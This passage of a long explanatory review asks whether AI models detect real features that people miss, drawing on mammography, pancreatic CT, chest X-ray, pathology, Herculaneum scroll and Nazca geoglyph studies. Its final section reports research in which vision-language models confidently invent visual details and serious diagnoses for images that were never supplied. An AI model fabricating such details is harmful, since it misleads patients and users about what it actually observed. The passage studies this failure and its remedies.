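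*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a similar review of 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of thin slices through the breast. A newer version of Transpara gave 19 of the examinations a low score and no marks. It marked the right place in 16 of the other 27 and the wrong place in 11.

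| Mammograms | High or intermediate score | Mark in the right place | Mark in the wrong place | Right place, and reviewers classed the site as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before diagnosis at screening, model A | 43 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| Four years before diagnosis at screening, model B | 47 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Before interval cancers, ordinary mammography | 120 | 93 | 27 | 37 |
| Before interval cancers, tomosynthesis | 27 | 16 | 11 | 1 |

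The two reviews of interval cancers differ widely in the last column. In the ordinary mammograms, reviewers classed 56 sites as negative, and the system had marked 37 of them correctly. In the tomosynthesis study, seven of the sites that reviewers classed as negative came from examinations with marks, and only one mark was in the right place. If the system could detect tumours that people can't see, it should have done better than one in seven.

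Part of the gap may arise because Moshina and colleagues counted a match only if the highest-scoring mark fell on the tumour, which makes lucky matches less likely. Tomosynthesis also shows radiologists more, so what they still can't see may be harder for software to detect too. The sample of seven cases is also very small. In the ordinary mammograms, "negative" did not always mean invisible, since 13 of the 37 sites had some visible feature that the reviewers considered normal.

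Koch and colleagues started from 305 interval cancers, so the 93 correct marks cover only about 30% of them. Only 25 of those sites, or 8% of the 305, had signs clear enough that a radiologist might have acted on them. The researchers doubted that AI support would lead to earlier diagnosis of most of the rest, because radiologists would still decide whom to call back.

The reviewers in both studies knew where each cancer was. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists in Switzerland and Germany instead read mammograms that preceded interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing the location of any tumour or seeing any AI output. Among the 119 cancers whose mammograms the AI system could also process, the radiologists found something worth investigating in 37 and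 nothing in the other 82.

The system scored scans from 0 to 100. It gave 50 or more to 51.4% of the cancers in which the radiologists found something, but to only 13.4% of those in which they found nothing. In a reference group of women without breast cancer, supplied by the manufacturer, 13.4% also scored 50 or more. At that threshold, the system was as likely to flag a woman without breast cancer as it was to flag a cancer that the radiologists could not see.

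This is the strongest evidence against reading the Norwegian results as showing a general ability to see hidden tumours. It is not decisive, because the study used another product, did not report whether marks matched tumour sites, and could not analyse about half of the mammograms for technical reasons. The group of 82 was also less clear-cut than it sounds, because at least one of the three radiologists had given 42 of those mammograms a rating that was supposed to trigger a discussion.

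### Seeing a tumour and predicting one

Some of these models may be predicting cancer rather than detecting it. A detection is a perceptual claim that a tumour is visible in this image, while a risk prediction concerns the future and can be correct even when the breast contains no tumour. The software in the Swiss study reports both. Its case score measures confidence that the mammogram includes a cancer now. Its risk score estimates the chance of a diagnosis within two years, using the woman's age and regional cancer rates as well as the image.

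A mark on a scan and a predicted risk need different tests. A mark is right or wrong for each woman, but a predicted risk of 3% is right if about 3 in 100 women with that prediction develop cancer, so one woman's outcome can't show that it's wrong. An annotator looking at one image can't judge the predicted risk.

Models built only to predict risk also produce scores that rise as diagnosis approaches. HealthDay's *AI based risk scores from screening mammograms predict cancer risk* describes a study in which the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 817 women with cancer and 53,197 without. Their model estimates five-year risk from the image alone, and its median score for the women with cancer rose from 2.1 six years before diagnosis to 6.6 at diagnosis. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that a model has found a particular tumour. This also applies to results like those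 in RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026), where three commercial detection systems gave higher scores on average up to six years before diagnosis.

Comparing a woman's two breasts is more informative, because both have the same age, genes and medical history. Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, made this comparison using records of 116,495 Norwegian women who had attended at least three screening rounds. In women whose cancer was found at the third round, the scores of the two breasts differed by an average of 21.3 points at the first round, 30.7 at the second and 79.0 at the third. The breast in which cancer was later found already had the higher average score four to six years before detection. General risk factors can't easily explain a difference between left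 and right, but a benign change that makes cancer more likely in one breast could, so the early difference doesn't prove that a tumour was already present.

If a developer replaces annotators' labels with later diagnoses, a mammogram taken four years before diagnosis may be labelled "tumour present" even though the tumour was too small to leave any trace. That label trains the model to report a tumour that the image doesn't show. It would be safer to use such a mammogram to train a risk score, and to label a tumour as present only when a later diagnosis and a sign at the same site support each other. This rule leaves out tumours that only a model can detect.

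### Pancreatic cancer on CT scans reported as normal

REDMOD, a model that measures the texture of the pancreas on a CT scan, is the clearest recent case of a model that responds to something people can't see. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, published in 2026, reports a test of REDMOD on scans of 63 people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 430 who did not. Radiologists had originally read the scans as showing no cancer.

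REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the scans that preceded cancer, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who reviewed the scans for comparison flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% and the radiologists flagged 23.0%. Most of the model's predictive power came from fine texture patterns that appear only after mathematical filtering, so enlarging the image would not let a radiologist check them.

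REDMOD's output is closer to a risk prediction than to a claim about what the scan shows. Mayo Clinic, which developed it, describes it as flagging elevated risk before any mass is visible. The texture it measures might reflect a tumour too small to see, or a diseased pancreas in which tumours are more likely to form. Age may also have contributed a little. According to BMJ Group, the comparison patients were matched by age but still averaged 64 years, against 69 for those who developed cancer.

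How useful such a flag is depends on how common early cancer is among the people scanned. In a separate group of 539 people without pancreatic cancer, REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3%. At that rate, it would raise about 80 false alarms among the 430 healthy people in the main test, alongside 46 detected cancers, so roughly 36% of its flags would be correct. If 1 in 100 people scanned had an early cancer, then among 10,000 people the model would find 73 of the 100 cancers and raise about 1,850 false alarms, and under 4% of its flags would be correct. Mayo Clinic has begun a study that follows patients at elevated risk and will measure false alarms directly.

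Models that look for an actual lesion in the pancreas can be far more precise. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that one such model, PANDA, correctly cleared 99.9% of patients without the disease in a retrospective evaluation of 20,530 consecutive patients. The review found no imaging study showing that such software leads to earlier-stage diagnosis or longer survival.

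### Lung cancer on chest X-rays reported as normal

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger follow-up. The randomised trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by English family doctors. An AI system checked every X-ray for 29 kinds of abnormality, and the people who wrote the reports could see its marks. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients.

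| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| AI normal | 22 | 33 |

In the 53 cases where only the AI output was abnormal, the median time to diagnosis was 106 days. A lung cancer diagnosed that soon was very probably present at the time of the X-ray, so tumour growth after the scan is less of a concern here than with the four-year-old mammograms. But the AI output counted as abnormal if it included any of the 29 findings, so a case where the software flagged an enlarged heart and missed the tumour would still be among the 53. The number of cancers that the software found and the reports missed is therefore at most 53.

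Experienced reviewers also examined 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed. They found nothing to act on in 21,511 of them, of which 57 (about 0.3%) were later linked to a diagnosis of lung cancer, compared with 0.6% of all X-rays in the trial. The reviewers were sometimes wrong, but their rejections were informative. A developer who treated all 21,511 disagreements as possible missed cancers would mostly add errors.

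The results for nodules look worse for the reviewers. They rejected 5,783 of the software's nodule findings, and 150 of these (2.6%) were later linked to lung cancer, more than four times the average rate. An X-ray can have several labels, and reviewers often accepted an "opacity" on X-rays of patients with cancer, so much of the disagreement may be only about whether to call the same shadow a nodule. The trial used the reviewers' opinion as the reference standard, so all 150 count as false positives in its published precision for nodules.

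Other work on chest X-rays has found that both radiologists and software miss nodules. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, cites one study in which software found 69 of 131 nodules that had gone unreported in routine practice. In another, radiologists missed 91 nodules that the software detected, and the software missed 68 that radiologists detected.

LungIMPACT mainly tested whether patients benefit when X-rays flagged by the software go to the front of the queue, and it found no benefit. The median time to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 44 days with priority and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Reports came sooner with priority, but patients still had to wait for a CT scan.

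### What acting on the marks gains and costs

In screening trials, marks affect the care of real patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If either radiologist or the software flagged it as suspicious, the case went to a meeting to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests.

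The two radiologists alone would have found 105 cancers, and the software led to 10 more being found. It also added 861 cases to the meetings and led to 149 more women being called back, about 15 for each additional cancer. Nine of those 10 cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a hormone-sensitive, slowly dividing type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type.

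At the meetings, radiologists dismissed 712 of the 861 additional cases without further tests, and the study counted these as negative. If any of those women had a tumour that the radiologists could not see even with the AI marks, the study recorded the software's correct finding as a false alarm. Only later follow-up could correct that, so the software's published precision is a minimum.

In larger studies, AI support raised the number of cancers found without much change in how many women had to come back.

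| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Women called back per 1,000, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomised) | 5.0, 6.4 | 20, 22 (interim result) |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | 5.0, 5.7 | No significant change |
| PRAIM, Germany (observational) | 5.7, 6.7 | 38.3, 37.4 |
| AI as third reader, Germany | 6.8, 7.5 | 44.9, 54.6 |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, gives the detection rates for MASAI and AI-STREAM. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, gives MASAI's interim figures for women called back, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the PRAIM figures. The first review advises against averaging the trials because they addressed different questions. In MASAI, for example, the software sent low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to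 two, and it also showed them its marks, so the gain can't be credited to the marks alone.

Radiologists in MASAI could ignore a mark, whereas in the third-reader study every high score required a discussion. That probably helps explain why so few additional women were called back in Sweden. It also means that the additional cancers were mostly ones that a radiologist could accept as suspicious once the software had marked them. A trial of this design can't show the value of marks that no radiologist would accept. Testing those would require something like an MRI scan for every woman with a high score, which Martiniussen and colleagues warn would dramatically increase the number of women called back and strain screening services.

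A biopsy can confirm that a marked area is cancer, but not that finding it helped the woman, since some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed her. If earlier detection is useful, fewer cancers should appear between screenings (interval cancers). The 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rate of interval cancers in MASAI was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Norway's rate is 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations. If Sweden's is similar, a 12% fall would mean about 0.2 fewer per 1,000, compared with 1.4 more found at screening. In that case, most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening round or not at all.

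## Case reports of model findings that were first counted as errors

A later diagnosis can confirm a model's mark on a medical scan, but most images don't show a patient whose health can be followed. People have confirmed other doubtful findings by checking the original records, making a sharper scan or visiting the site. These cases show that a model can be right about something people had rejected or never noticed. To judge how often that happens, we also need to know how many of the model's other findings turned out to be wrong.

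### Tumour on two slides labelled normal

In *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (2017), Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues trained a Google model on CAMELYON16, the collection of lymph node slides on which hurried pathologists had missed many small deposits. The model estimated the probability of tumour in the middle of each 299 × 299 pixel square, and its estimates across a slide formed a map of suspicious areas. The maps showed tumour on two training slides labelled normal, numbers 086 and 144.

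The two slides did contain tumour, but the competition's organisers traced both wrong labels to data processing errors and said that the patients were unaffected. The slides are therefore evidence that a model can expose a wrong label, but not that a pathologist overlooked anything. Liu and colleagues also found seven tumour slides with incomplete outlines. The annotators may have missed the rest of the tumour, or they may have seen it and not outlined it.

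Both mislabelled slides were in the training set, so training had pushed the model to call that tumour normal. It flagged the tumour anyway, probably because the mistake was unrelated to how the tumour looked. The model's "normal" examples came evenly from all the training slides, so these two supplied only about 1% of them. Correctly labelled tumour elsewhere outweighed the errors.

Many of the model's other marks were wrong. At a setting that allowed an average of eight false positives per tumour-free slide, it found 92.4% of the tumours in the test set. Many of the false positives were on out-of-focus tissue, harmless immune cells or flaws from slide preparation. At this setting, a pathologist who dismissed every mark on a slide labelled normal would almost always be right, but would also dismiss the tumours on slides 086 and 144.

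### Ink on burnt papyrus

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and opening a scroll by hand risks destroying it. Researchers instead scan the closed scroll with X-rays, trace the rolled-up sheet through the three-dimensional scan and flatten it digitally. Most of the text is still invisible after this, because the scribes mainly used carbon-based ink and the papyrus has also turned to carbon. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that ink may appear as a faint difference in brightness, a slight relief or a subtle change in texture, and that its appearance varies even within a scroll.

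Neural networks can detect these traces, but when a network marks a spot as ink, a person looking at the same spot in the scan usually can't confirm it. A sceptic therefore has good reason to ask whether the writing is an artefact of the network.

*First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (Vesuvius Challenge, 2023) describes a finding from the Vesuvius Challenge, an open competition that began in March 2023. A contestant, Casey Handmer, stared at flattened scans for hours and noticed a cracked texture in the shape of a letter. Luke Farritor, a student, labelled a few dozen strokes of this "crackle", trained a model on them and used its output to find more. The model began to mark traces that Farritor couldn't see, and some of them formed the Greek word ΠΟΡΦΥΡΑϹ, "purple". Specialists in papyrus texts independently marked the same 13 letters in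 the image, though with varying confidence.

Another contestant, Youssef Nader, found the same word by a different method. He took models trained on detached fragments, whose ink shows up in infrared photographs, and adapted them to the scroll without searching for crackle. His image was clearer than Farritor's, and the papyrologists agreed more strongly about the letters. But the replication was not blind, because Nader had seen Farritor's early results and chose the same area, and he labelled marks that looked to him like letters.

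The two then joined Julian Schilliger, who had written software for tracing the papyrus sheets. Their entry won the competition's Grand Prize with 15 columns of text from the scroll PHerc. Paris. 4, more than 2,000 characters in all. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) estimated that this was about 5% of the scroll.

In June 2026, Angelotti and colleagues reported that they had read what remains of another scroll, PHerc. 1667, from end to end. Scholars had given it a readability score of zero after an attempt to open it in the 1980s, according to the University of Kentucky. The surviving part is an inner core 8 cm high, from a roll that once measured 19 to 24 cm. It preserves the lower parts of 22 columns, apparently from a Stoic work on ethics. Nine papyrologists produced the transcription. They could not securely read the traces of ink on 33 of the 860 square centimetres of writing surface (about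 4%).

### What each safeguard rules out

An ink model looks at a small window of papyrus at a time, about 0.6 mm across for PHerc. 1667. Vesuvius Challenge reported at the time that the first letters to appear in that scroll were 5 to 6 mm in size, so each window covered only about 1% of a letter's area. The model estimates where there is ink in the window, and letters appear only when a program joins the results. With such a small window, the model can mistake a crack for ink, but it can't use patterns in the alphabet or in Greek to complete a half-visible letter or word.

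The Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* discouraged windows wider than half a millimetre. The competition's current rules, in *Open Prizes*, allow wider windows but warn that they make it easier for a model to invent plausible letters. Teams that use them must show that the text is real, for example by finding plausible text in a region the model has never seen.

Held-out regions guard against memorisation, which small windows do not prevent. Suppose a person imagines a letter on a patch of papyrus, draws it as a label and trains a model on it. The model can learn to recognise the fibres in that patch and reproduce the drawing, which then looks like a detection. The rules therefore forbid any overlap between the papyrus a team trains on and the papyrus it claims to have read. Held-out regions don't help if the labels consistently confuse ink with some kind of damage, because the model will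 repeat the confusion on new papyrus.

The letters are less likely to come from a quirk of one network or one person's labels if several architectures and teams find them. The 2023 winners obtained similar text from three types of network, and other teams, with their own models and labels, produced extremely similar images of the same area. The organisers also ran the winning code themselves to check that nobody had hidden pictures of letters in a model.

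But all these teams used the same X-ray scan and mostly the same flattened sheets, which the organisers had supplied, so an error in tracing a sheet could mislead every team. Vesuvius Challenge's *From CT scan to ancient text* warns that ink models can produce very letter-like shapes where the traced surface is badly distorted. The winners partly addressed this by retracing some well-known areas with Schilliger's software, and the same writing appeared.

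The strongest check came from a new scan of PHerc. Paris. 4, which Angelotti and colleagues made at 2.4 micrometres per pixel instead of 7.9. In cross-sections of the new scan, a person can see the ink as bright deposits on the papyrus. When the researchers projected these deposits onto the flattened sheet, the deposits lined up with the text from 2023, a match that Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) describes as one-to-one. Memorised or imagined letters would not line up with physical deposits in this way.

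The comparison has limits. Angelotti and colleagues present it mainly as images, without counting the letters or strokes that failed to match. They used another neural network to outline the deposits in three dimensions, although the deposits are visible without it. The check also requires ink that shows up unusually well. The ink in PHerc. 1667 mostly doesn't, so the reading of that scroll depends on the other safeguards.

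### The papyrologists' judgement

Papyrologists make the final decision on whether marks are text, based on stroke shapes, letter forms, spacing and context, as Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* describes. For PHerc. 1667, they accepted a reading if the traced surface fitted the papyrus closely, the letters kept their shape across repeated runs, and colleagues either endorsed it independently or reached a consensus. The transcription puts a dot under each uncertain letter and square brackets around letters restored where the papyrus is lost. In a third scroll, PHerc. 139, the title reads "Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8", with three letters of the author's name in brackets.

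Meaning is good evidence here because the ink models contain no information about Greek, and random specks would not form 2,000 characters of connected philosophical prose. A single word is much weaker evidence. If Greek has 100,000 eight-letter word forms, eight letters drawn at random from an alphabet of 24 would spell one of them about once in a million tries. If every trace is so faint that a reader could take it for any of three letters, the chance of being able to read a word there rises to about 0.6%. Someone who examined 100 such places would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one word by luck.

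Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, describe a dispute about such a short text. The competition offered $50,000 for ten readable letters within four square centimetres, and its reviewers examined 25 submissions on this scroll. Several teams found the same area but had only seven, eight or nine letters. For almost a month, the papyrologists could read τοδιαυτο but could not agree on the next letter, whose traces could be a mu or a nu.

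Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill then submitted a slightly clearer image, which showed a diagonal stroke like the one in an earlier alpha. The papyrologists agreed for the first time that the traces were two letters, αι. The three readings look so similar in ancient capitals that scribes often confused them. Bodill had proposed a phrase meaning "that which is in itself desirable", which has parallels in Aristotle and Philodemus.

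The parallels support the reading, but they also gave everyone an idea of what to look for. Bodill has a degree in Latin and Ancient Greek and has spent hundreds of hours drawing ink labels for the scrolls by hand, so knowledge of Greek can enter a model through its labels even if the network itself contains none. The ban on overlapping regions matters most here because labels drawn elsewhere can't add a missing stroke to a particular letter. Several unsuccessful submissions were not false findings, since they contained the same letters as the winning one.

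### When a model's output becomes its next training label

Nobody can label most of the ink in a closed scroll by eye, so teams use a model's own predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels. For PHerc. 1667, Angelotti and colleagues began with a model trained on opened fragments, where infrared photographs show the ink. They ran it on the scroll, and an expert refined the predictions into new labels. They then trained the model on those labels and ran it again, for five rounds in total.

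This can go wrong in two ways. If the expert accepts a crack as a stroke, the next model gives cracks higher ink scores and proposes more of them. If no model has yet found some faint ink, the labels record it as blank papyrus. When Angelotti and colleagues trained models to compare the five rounds, they counted every unmarked pixel in a training tile as "no ink". Faint ink that earlier rounds had missed therefore trained the next model to ignore similar ink, as an annotator's misses would.

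For that comparison, the researchers trained matching models on the successive sets of labels and applied them to a column that none had trained on. More text became visible as the sets grew. Memorised labels can't explain this, but the column had no reference labels, so the researchers judged the images by eye and could not count false strokes or missed ink. The labelling process did not create the first letters found in this scroll, because they appeared before anyone had drawn a label on it.

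Nader's model for the 2023 prize carried more risk because he eventually removed the fragments from its training data, which left only labels based on earlier predictions and his own guesses about letter shapes. The later match with visible ink in the same scroll is reassuring, but most scrolls have no such check.

In *Native ink detection, measured and hardened*, Nieuwlaar tried to measure how far a model copies the predictions it learns from. He trained one model with additional pseudo-labels, which came from another model's reading of a clearer scan, and a second model without them. He then scored both against two reference maps of a segment that neither had trained on. One map came from the same family of models as the pseudo-labels, and the other came from a different model and a different scan.

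| Reference map | AUC without the additional labels | AUC with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the pseudo-labels | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.014 |
| Different model and scan | 0.909 | 0.915 | 0.006 |

Less than half of the gain remained under the independent reference. Some of the rest of the gain may be imitation, though a noisier reference map would also shrink the difference. Nieuwlaar also shifted the reference by about 2 mm, so that the marked ink no longer lined up with the real ink. A model that responds only to ink should score close to 0.5 on this check. The official models scored 0.60 to 0.69, and the one with the additional labels scored 0.70 to 0.77. It may have learned where writing tends to appear as well as what ink looks like.

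He also measured false alarms on a segment known to be blank. When he set the official model to detect 80% of the ink patches on an inked segment, it flagged 26.9% of the blank papyrus. He chose the two segments deliberately, so that rate is not an average for the scrolls. Still, a single mark from such a model is poor evidence of ink, so readers have to rely on how the marks are arranged.

Nieuwlaar then built a filter to remove false marks by rejecting any detection that was not darker than the papyrus around it. At a stricter setting, it cut the flagged share of the blank segment from 11.6% to 3.7%. Other contributors objected that known ink often looks brighter than papyrus. He then tested the filter on known ink and found a problem that testing on blank papyrus could not have shown. The filter removed between half and two-thirds of the ink, so he switched it off by default.

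### Faint figures in the Nazca desert

The ancient inhabitants of Peru's Nazca region drew large figures on the desert floor by clearing away surface stones. *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (2024) reports 303 new figures from six months of fieldwork. The archaeologist Masato Sakai worked with IBM on a model that searched aerial images. According to National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered*, people had overlooked these figures because they were smaller than the famous ones, eroded, and low in contrast against a mottled surface.

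heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs* gives the number of locations that the model proposed, and Xataka On's *Japanese Scientists Discovered 303 Geoglyphs in the Nazca Desert by Using AI* gives the number of new figures that it had suggested.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Locations proposed by the model | 47,410 |
| Candidates that archaeologists judged promising | 1,309 |
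| New figures confirmed in the field | 303 |
| Confirmed figures that the model had suggested | 178 |

The archaeologists kept fewer than 3% of the model's proposals as promising candidates. They confirmed 178 of its suggestions, about 14% of the candidates and one in 266 of all proposals. Both rates are minimums because, according to Smithsonian magazine, the team travelled to only some of the locations. Inspection took more than 2,600 hours, or almost nine hours for each new figure.

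Some of the roughly 46,000 rejected proposals may also have been real. *Unstructured satellite survey detects up to 20% of archaeological sites in coastal valleys of southern Peru* compared what people could find in satellite images with earlier surveys on foot. People using the images found at most a fifth of the known sites. Many of the others may leave no trace that a satellite can record, whereas a Nazca figure should be visible from above unless it has eroded. Even so, rejecting a faint candidate from an image is weak evidence that no figure is there.

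A visit to the site can show whether a line is a row of cleared stones or a tyre track. But the archaeologists who checked the candidates on the ground knew what the model had proposed, which could have influenced how they interpreted very faint lines. Smithsonian magazine published photographs of six of the figures with white outlines added. A stricter test would have been to send people to a mixture of proposed and randomly chosen places without telling them which was which.

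In a smaller project in Mesopotamia, archaeologists also screened a model's suggestions. *AI-ming backwards* combined recent satellite images with photographs from CORONA, an American spy-satellite programme of the 1960s and early 1970s, which show landscapes that have since changed. In a test on 20 locations, the best model found seven of the eight known sites and wrongly flagged one of the 12 locations without a site. A model trained only on the recent images found four of the eight sites.

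Wrongly flagging one in 12 empty locations is a high rate when sites are rare. If 10 of 1,000 locations contained a site, the best model would find about nine of them and raise about 82 false alarms, so roughly 10% of its suggestions would be right. The researchers added predictions to their field surveys only after experts had approved them. This avoids many wasted trips, but no one visits the sites that a model can detect and experts can't recognise.

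### Why confirmed cases are a poor sample

Researchers are more likely to write up a model's finding of tumour on a slide labelled normal if the finding is correct. If the model mistook a blurred immune cell for tumour, they usually just count it as a false positive. Suppose a model makes 10,000 findings that contradict the labels, and 100 are true. If researchers write up 20 of the true findings and 10 of the 9,900 false ones, two-thirds of the published findings will be true, compared with 1% of all the findings.

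Reports of lung nodules that experts missed can mislead in the same way. The counts from the two nodule studies mentioned earlier show how many overlooked nodules the software found, but not how often it marked a spot with no nodule.

The English chest X-ray trial, LungIMPACT, gives a better idea of the balance because it also followed the rejected findings. Of the rejected nodule findings, 150 were on X-rays later linked to lung cancer. Someone could have published those 150 as a series of nodules that experts had wrongly dismissed, but that would have left out the other 5,633 findings and assumed that each cancer was at the spot the software had marked.

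The scroll competition also announces mainly successes. The Vesuvius Challenge records that in November 2026 it awarded three more prizes for first letters, in PHerc. 211, 846A and 846B. All three were on a list of 20 scans in which nobody had yet found readable text. Finding no letters in the other 17 would not show that they are blank, because the model may not work on a given scroll's ink or the traced surface may have drifted off the papyrus. However, the competition does more than most to expose mistakes, because it requires entrants to publish their code and training data and to test their methods on papyrus with known ink.

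Researchers can avoid this selection by checking every finding marked wrong against the labels, or a random sample of them, and publishing the failures too. Penquitt and colleagues did this for a detector's supposed errors on COCO.

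## Tests of whether models see the details they report

The confirmed cases show that people can wrongly reject a model's claim, but a model can also report a specific detail that it never detected. Researchers can test for this by withholding the image, making the text in it illegible or asking about an object they know is absent. If the model still reports the detail, it has made it up, and nobody has to search the image to check.

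### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any image. One was about the type of fracture visible "in this chest X-ray". The right response was to point out that the image was missing, or at least to express uncertainty. The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, instead confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

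Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times for each. It often gave serious diagnoses, such as a heart attack or melanoma. Precise detail is therefore poor evidence that a model saw anything, though an annotator might assume that nobody would make up a whole number plate.

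Those models date from 2025, but later results are similar. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields. The models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57% to 75% of the time. The paper's remedy uses a separate network to measure how well the image matches the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Combined with other checks, it cut the rate to about 6%. This catches a blank or unrelated image, but if the question were about a woman behind a shop window, a photograph of the shopfront would pass whether or not she was there.

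A model that fails to notice a missing image may still use the images it receives, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image, because it's impossible to tell from a single answer whether the image contributed to it.

### Right answers without the image

A model can also invent a detail that happens to be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed, and report that the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They publish exact counts for three of the tests and three of the models. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models answered correctly without the image.

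| Test | Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
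| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

By these counts, the models kept between 47% and 75% of their accuracy without images, and Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate with images, kept the least. Some of the accuracy they kept comes from chance. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing would score about 20%. On a yes-or-no test such as VQA-RAD, one of the six, guessing would score 50%, so even a model that uses the scans would appear to keep most of its accuracy without them.

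A model can answer questions about images well without seeing the images, and not only through luck. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't accept images and trained it on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions from that test, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently contained enough hints to make this possible.

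The low scores in the last column also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below chance. Guesses based on the text were wrong on the remaining questions, so a model that still relies partly on the text can do worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues treat these scores as valid only for comparing the models used for the filtering.

To screen out questions that a model can answer without the image, test designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess than when asked the question as if the image were there. This screening would therefore miss some of those questions.

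### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H be the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores the image falls short of the best possible model by

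H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

An image adds little information when the model can usually guess the answer from the question. Suppose a set of training questions asks whether anyone is inside a shop, and the answer is "yes" 95% of the time. The photograph then adds only 0.29 bits per question on average, compared with 1 bit if half the answers were "yes", so the model loses little by always answering "yes". Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns from training how to handle them.

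By this argument, training allows a model to ignore the image but may not cause it to. Ahmed and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the training data. They paired each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and an unrelated image. They trained the model to decline to answer unless it had the right image. Before this, they trained the part that connects the vision encoder to the language model to match questions with the right images.

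The researchers applied the method to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds, and tested the 15 resulting versions on 1,000 new questions. The share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind.

With this remedy, models sometimes wrongly declined to answer about the right image. Across four training runs that differed only in the random seed, the same model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the time. If a model declines when details are faint, this remedy would make it leave out the same details that annotators' misses make it leave out.

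A language model judged each answer against a caption of the image, and captions, like labels, can omit details. People also found some answers hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 answers about wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 about blank images.

### Illegible text and unreadable clocks

A missing image is an extreme case, so Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, removed only the detail the models were asked about. They generated 600 synthetic scenes with features such as a badge too blurred to read or a clock without hands, and asked three small open models about each scene using five prompts. The mildest asked whether the name or time was clearly visible. The second politely asked the model to try to transcribe it, the next two were firmer, and the last demanded an answer "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". People judged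 whether each response contained an invented name, number or time.

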